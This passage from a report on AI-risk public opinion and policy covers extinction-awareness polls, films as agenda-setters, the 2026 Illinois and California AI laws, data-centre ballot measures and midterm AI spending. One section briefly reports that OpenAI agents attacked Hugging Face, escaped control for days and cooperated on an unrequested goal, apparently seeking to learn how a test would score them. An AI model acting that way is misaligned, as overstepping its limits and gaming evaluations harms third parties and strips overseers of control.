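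Being widely noticed didn't change opinion much, at least not immediately. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the 3-point rise is only about one and a half times the expected random error, so it could easily be chance. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults the same month, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that this was true of 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters, and that only 26% of Americans thought the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt. Without an earlier poll with the same wording, nobody can say how much the summer's events contributed to these views.

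It is also unclear how long the attention lasted. The October polls asked about the pace of AI, Congress's priorities and people's votes, but not whether people were still following the story. They found a lot of concern, as polls had before the summer. There is less evidence that people saw AI as a top issue. Only 1% named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's September poll, which was taken after the attack and in the same month as Amodei's essay.

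### Unprompted awareness since 2022

The best evidence that something changed in 2026 comes from an Existential Risk Observatory survey that asks people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. The Observatory has asked this open-ended question five times since the month after ChatGPT's launch. It counts people as aware if they write "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". Its latest post is undated but had appeared by 30 August, so the 34% awareness it reports can't reflect anything that happened in September.

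The Observatory gives only the shares. The other columns follow from them, assuming 300 people each time and a last survey in August.

| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

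The standard error is the typical size of the accidental difference between two samples. For the last rise it is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

A 10-point rise is 2.7 times the standard error. If awareness hadn't changed, two random samples would differ by at least this much in fewer than 1% of cases. Awareness probably did rise, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

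Awareness rose most slowly between April 2023 and April 2024, the year that began with the extinction statement and included the Bletchley Park summit. The rise was 3 points, which could be chance. This fits the search data and suggests that the most famous expert warning did little to change what people say unprompted. But the Observatory ran its 2024 survey eleven months after the statement, and its 2026 survey within weeks of the attack. The table would not show an effect that had faded by Christmas 2023, and the 2026 rise may fade too.

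It's also unclear whether the attack caused the latest rise. The period began in December 2025, and the Observatory suggests both faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" as causes. Engagious's participants were mostly unaware of the attack in the month the survey was published.

The Observatory claims in its title that "the curve is steepening", but rightly calls this more speculative in the text. Awareness rose 0.8 points a month faster in 2026 than over the previous twenty months, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 0.6, so awareness could have been rising at a steady rate since 2024.

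All these calculations assume random samples of the public, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These people spend a lot of time online and may hear more about AI than most people do. The Observatory doesn't report weighting their answers to match the population. A larger sample would reduce the standard error, but it wouldn't correct any bias from recruiting this way.

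Two other surveys suggest how far off the level could be. Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults on Prolific in summer 2024 and weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. When YouGov gave British respondents a list, 17% picked AI, so people seem more likely to choose it when they see it listed. In America the difference goes the other way. In August 2025, 16% picked AI from YouGov's list, while four months later 24% named it in response to the Observatory's question, which had no list. Timing and the number of answers people gave may explain some of that gap, but it's also what one would expect if the Observatory's participants were more alert to AI than most Americans.

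A change between surveys should be more reliable than the level in any one survey, as long as the same sort of people answer each time. But even changes are less reliable than they used to be, because some participants may now paste an open question into a chatbot, and a chatbot is quite likely to mention AI when asked for three possible causes of human extinction.

The number can also understate awareness. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post pointed out that someone can know all about the warnings and still think nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more likely. Another reader thought that if a quarter of the public already listed AI, the work of raising awareness was almost done. The Observatory thought "we're not there yet", because a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction still seemed unlikely. That reader and the Observatory disagree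 more about the goal than about the survey. A campaigner who wants salience would find it hard to justify spending a second year on getting more people to list AI.

### What films have achieved

A film is one of the few ways to draw public attention to an issue without waiting for a disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues list five films that they say made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public, from *The Day After* in 1983 to the documentary *13th* in 2016, but they don't give the size of any effect. Researchers who have measured the effects of films have usually found them to be modest and short-lived.

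About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in one evening. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak discussed its impact in *American Psychologist* in 1985. Studies from the time mostly found that it made people think more about nuclear war but did little to change their opinions on defence policy. Many viewers already knew that nuclear war would be horrible, and the film didn't show which policy would prevent it. A film about human extinction caused by AI could easily have the same problem.

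Researchers know more about *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed people before and after they saw it. Afterwards, viewers knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. A month later, though, they had not reliably acted on this willingness.

Grant Jacobsen (2011) compared purchases of voluntary carbon offsets in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with purchases elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases near the cinemas rose by 50% relative to other areas. At other times, purchases in the two groups of areas followed similar patterns. This is good evidence that the film led some people to buy offsets. But few people bought offsets to begin with, so a 50% rise was a small number of buyers,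 and Jacobsen found little sign that they bought again a year later.

A film can also get more coverage than the science behind it. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) studied *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which climate change freezes New York, and found that it generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the UN's climate panel. People who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than people who hadn't. But only about a tenth of American adults saw it in the cinema, so national opinion barely changed.

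No comparable study of an AI documentary seems to exist. Anyone releasing such a film could run one fairly cheaply by opening it in some cities a month before others and counting calls to legislators from both groups of cities.

Older films about AI already affect how people respond to news about it. When Engagious told participants about the Hugging Face attack, the participants mentioned *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like a problem for superheroes. The stories evidently didn't stop people in the Engagious groups from taking the attack seriously.

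*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear power station, opened on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. The timing was a coincidence, but campaigners can keep a good film ready and offer screenings in the week when an incident makes people want to know more.

### What to prepare before an event

Campaigners can't know when the next incident will come, but they can prepare most of what they will need in advance. Congress, for example, had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without agreeing on a comprehensive law. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in March 1989, it could draw on years of earlier drafts, and it passed a comprehensive law in August 1990.

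- **A request.** It should be specific enough for a legislator to act on and should deal with what went wrong. After an attack like July's, mandatory incident reports are an obvious candidate. A ban on chatbots for teenagers would look like opportunism.
- **A plain account.** People who have never heard of Hugging Face need to know in three or four sentences what the agents were supposed to do, what they did and who was harmed. A technically competent person should check it before anyone uses it.
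- **Answers to the first objections.** Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"
- **A baseline.** Without a survey from before the event, nobody can measure its effect. Annenberg had interviewed its panel twice by 19 July, and if it puts the same questions to the same people again, the comparison will be worth more than any single poll from September.

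Campaigners should also expect to tell people the news themselves. A campaigner who assumed in August that everyone had seen the headlines would have left out the news, which was the part of the message that made the difference in Engagious's groups.

### Claiming too much afterwards

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days, and that agents can cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. It isn't evidence that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. If METR is right, they were mostly trying to learn how a test would score them. That still worries researchers who fear loss of control, because it means a system can do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal. But a campaigner who tells Denise that AI "tried to take over the internet" is describing Amodei's scenario for the future as if it had happened in July.

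Exaggeration also helps opponents. In Birkland's research, some groups try to contain an issue after an event, and a false claim gives them something easy to correct. The company could truthfully reply that nobody had tried to take over the internet, and the argument would shift from its safeguards to the campaigner's honesty.

It is just as tempting to overstate public concern. The headline "A third of Americans now see AI as an extinction risk" would exaggerate the findings of a survey of 300 paid participants, who could each name three dangers. Someone who repeats the claim to a senator's staff may learn that the staff have their own poll, which ranks AI near the bottom.

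Predictions made in the excitement after an incident can also prove to be false alarms. If a campaigner says in August that a much worse attack is coming within months, and OpenAI's new safeguards then work, Denise will have heard a frightening forecast and seen nothing happen. The campaigner would do better to tell her what went wrong, what would make it less likely to happen again, and that nobody knows when the next incident will come.

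## Turning concern into votes and laws

Legislatures pass many laws that few voters have heard of. In 2026, Illinois and California passed AI safety laws although hardly any voters named the subject as their top issue. Campaigners therefore have to choose between spending the next year raising public concern about AI and spending it briefing the people who write the laws. Judging by what happened in 2026, the better choice seems to depend mostly on whether AI companies would fight the law.

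### When few voters are watching

The best-known argument that public attention matters is in political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely follow the rules on them, so political parties mostly leave those rules to organised managers. Culpepper calls this *quiet politics*. According to Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), he uses "salience" in much the same sense as pollsters who rank issues.

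Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted from his book in Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). Legislators who don't understand a technical subject ask the companies that do, and voters who aren't paying attention don't punish them for taking the companies' advice. Once voters are paying attention, a legislator who wants to be re-elected has a reason to reject it. Culpepper thinks companies owe their influence to lobbying and legislators' deference much more than to campaign donations.

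AI looks well suited to quiet politics, because it is technical and the companies know far more about their models than any government. But Morgan and Ibsen also describe public fights that business won. Swiss voters rejected a higher inheritance tax after business groups warned that it would drive investment away, although 67.9% voted in 2013 to limit executive pay despite business opposition. German banks got looser capital rules by persuading other firms and trade unions that small companies would otherwise lose credit. AI companies can similarly argue that strict rules would let China get ahead.

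The importance voters give an issue can also change quickly. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, and two years later the country voted to leave the European Union. But the governing party had promised a referendum, which most campaigners cannot secure.

Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that voters can influence policy on only a few issues at a time because their attention is limited, and that companies lose much of their advantage when they disagree with each other.

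### When legislators listen anyway

The opposite view is that broad agreement and some direct work with legislators can be enough. If eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, a legislator takes little risk by voting for a safety bill. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators also consider opinions voters don't hold yet but might form if something went wrong and an opponent blamed the legislator for it. By this reasoning, a legislator could see a vote against testing AI models as politically risky even in a year when no voters are asking about it.

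Nuclear security offers a good precedent for passing a law without a mass movement behind it. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, a plan to help secure its weapons failed in Congress because members feared that voters in a recession would resent sending money abroad. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then brought colleagues together for a briefing by experts, and within weeks the Senate approved a version of the plan by 86 votes to 8. The comparison with AI is imperfect because no American industry stood to lose from securing Soviet warheads.

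ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk, has tried something similar in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, who worked on the campaign, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary, had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The supporters signed a public statement, so anyone can check this.

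It's a real achievement for a small organisation, and it suggests that legislators can take extinction seriously when somebody explains it to them in person. But the two houses at Westminster have over 1,400 members, so the supporters would make up about 7% of the total even if they all sat there. The signatures haven't produced the law either. The British government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most powerful systems. A sceptic could say that signing a statement is about as easy for a politician as telling a pollster one is worried.

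### Three measures from 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a poll a month earlier, only 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues. Even so, the state senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

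| Measure | What developers have to do | Supporters | Objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed 6 July | Publish a safety framework, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic, the nonprofit Secure AI | TechNet, an industry group, over the audits |
| California SB 813, signed 9 September | Nothing; the state approves expert auditors whom companies may hire | Fathom (its sponsor), OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce |
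| White House accord, signed 29 September | Nothing enforceable; signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | President Trump and six technology companies | |

The Illinois law is the most demanding of the three. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably only a handful of developers. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in 2027, but most duties, including audits, do not start until 2028.

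Fines reach $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, says a more basic weakness is that auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework can pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

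California's SB 813 is weaker still, and news reports make this easy to miss. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* describes a new state commission that will write voluntary safety standards. The bill included such a commission in July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. Instead, an existing agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors and to convene working groups. The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit (Section 8898.4). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary,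 but not in the headline.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines. Public attention may have encouraged OpenAI to announce its support in the hours before the signing, but that attention came too late to change the bill's text.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord looks like an attempt to satisfy a worried public without passing a law, although some of the companies may well keep their promises. It came after Amodei's call for a slowdown and five weeks before an election, so low public attention can hardly explain it.

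Neither theory fits these measures perfectly. Illinois legislators required outside audits over TechNet's objections, with very little public attention, so companies don't always get their way in quiet politics. But the industry was divided, and the two developers voters are most likely to know supported the bill. In a June essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and for the government to block models that failed them. That goes well beyond either state's law, so the two developers weren't simply supporting the weakest rules.

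Advocates have a worse record when the industry is more united. When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he sided with technology companies that called it too rigid, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). A year later he signed a narrower law that Anthropic praised. Meta also welcomed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. One veto is not conclusive, but none of the laws that followed limits how powerful a model a company may build. Advocates can probably win transparency and audits without mass attention, but a law that slowed the leading companies against their will would be much harder to pass without it.

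### Data centres as an everyday problem

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, are the one part of AI that has become a local, everyday issue. In its October survey, Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, the split was 44% to 14%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 3 November, 42% of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue.

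That day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from one side, but if it's anywhere near correct, the opponents' success despite that gap is what Culpepper's theory predicts for an issue that people care about.

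Data centres also give ordinary people something they can act on, which most warnings about AI don't. Denise can't inspect OpenAI's models, but she can vote on whether her town allows a data centre, then drive past the site a year later and see whether the vote worked. Ohio voters had 21 such measures to decide.

The opponents' goals have little to do with losing control of AI. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people at their doors almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Many residents, particularly in Black communities that already live with industrial pollution, also want a say in what gets built near them.

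In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers who ran an August survey of 1,000 adults report that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. They asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
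| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Only the third reason is about AI itself, and it covers much more than catastrophe. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what many experts want, but this is only one person's answer.

The measures mostly deal with these local complaints. Many cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, while others limit its size, require a public vote or pause approvals for a set period, such as 180 days. A company could satisfy nearly all of them with a quiet building that has its own power supply, and still train a badly misaligned model there. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a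 25-megawatt cap.

People who want AI to slow down can reasonably argue that making computing power scarcer would help, because developers need enormous amounts of it. But the argument depends on how much construction voters actually stop. By Tom's Hardware's count, more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due by 2027. The count may omit projects that companies never announced because of a ban. But state law often protects projects that already have approval, and a company that can't build in one town can try the next.

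A ban across a large state would matter more. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. Even then, companies might build in other states or abroad. Limits on new sites could also favour the firms that already have the most computing power, by making existing sites more valuable. Such limits would not affect computers already in use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on computers that OpenAI already had.

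Campaigning on data centres therefore has the same weakness as other indirect messages, because people can win what they were promised without reducing the larger danger. But it does put campaigners in touch with voters who are angry at AI companies and have just learned that they can beat those companies. Nobody knows whether those voters would turn out again for a law on testing models.

### AI in the midterms

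Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, opposed each other on AI policy. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and its information on funders comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
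|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Large donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but the comparison is not very informative because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won without its money. Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent $3.7 million.

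The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was Alex Bores's June congressional primary in New York. Bores had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. He blamed AI "oligarchs", though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Many OpenAI employees were angry about his defeat, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

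After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. In one late exception, a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

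The money also failed to buy candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another main beneficiary, wants federal guardrails. If Culpepper is right that lobbying matters more than donations, the industry's lobbying of the new Congress will matter more than its campaign spending.

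Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won by 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the future centre of AI development before abruptly announcing a halt to new permits. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

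It is much harder to say whether AI decided any of these races. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. But voters could say the same about any number of issues, and when Reuters/Ipsos asked for a single top issue, at most 13% can have chosen AI. The two results are compatible if people saw data centres partly as a reason for their high electricity bills.

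In Ohio, about one voter in 40 would have had to switch from Brown back to Husted to produce a tie. Advertisements about data centres might have moved that many people, but so might petrol prices or anger at Trump in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The researchers writing for The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after accounting for party and ideology. However, people may adopt a candidate's view of data centres because they like the candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but mostly voted Republican anyway.

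Loss of control hardly featured in these campaigns. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention extinction in his victory speech, when he accused technology billionaires of warning about it while building bunkers. Denise could have seen all of Brown's advertisements without learning where either man stood on testing AI models.

### If AI becomes one party's issue

In November 2025, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that worry about AI was not tied to one party. A Pew survey from that month, cited by Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But by October 2026, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote. In the AP-NORC poll carried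 by the Los Angeles Times, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

These surveys used different questions, so they don't prove that the parties have moved apart. A 20-point gap is also ordinary in American politics. In the same Pew survey, the gap on immigration was 19 points in the other direction. The gap on environment and climate policy was 51 points, with 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters calling it very important.

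Opinion on climate change became partisan over time. In 1997 the two parties' supporters were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, as Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed, the share of Democrats who said so was over 30 points higher than the share of Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later examined decades of news coverage and found that Republicans seem to have become more sceptical partly in reaction to what prominent Democrats said. If the same happens with AI, every Democrat who wins by attacking the industry could draw more attention to the issue but also make Republican votes harder to find.

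An issue can become law when one party backs it, though. Democrats cared enough about climate change to pass the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without a single Republican vote. But in 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early, with no Democratic votes. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which passed with large majorities in both parties, have lasted much longer. A company deciding whether to invest in safety testing would have reason to take a law more seriously if both parties had supported it.

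Partisan division is an especially serious obstacle to federal AI regulation for the next two years. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out to NDTV Profit that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. It also needs the signature of Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. A bill that only Democrats support therefore has almost no chance of becoming federal law before 2029, however many of their voters care about it.

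AI hasn't yet become a partisan issue the way climate change has. Only five Illinois legislators voted against SB 315, and although all five were Republicans, the rest of their party voted for it. A former Republican congressman helps lead Public First, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the group backed, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. A campaigner in Ohio who wants to keep the issue bipartisan could look for a Republican sponsor before asking Brown, even though Brown would probably agree sooner.
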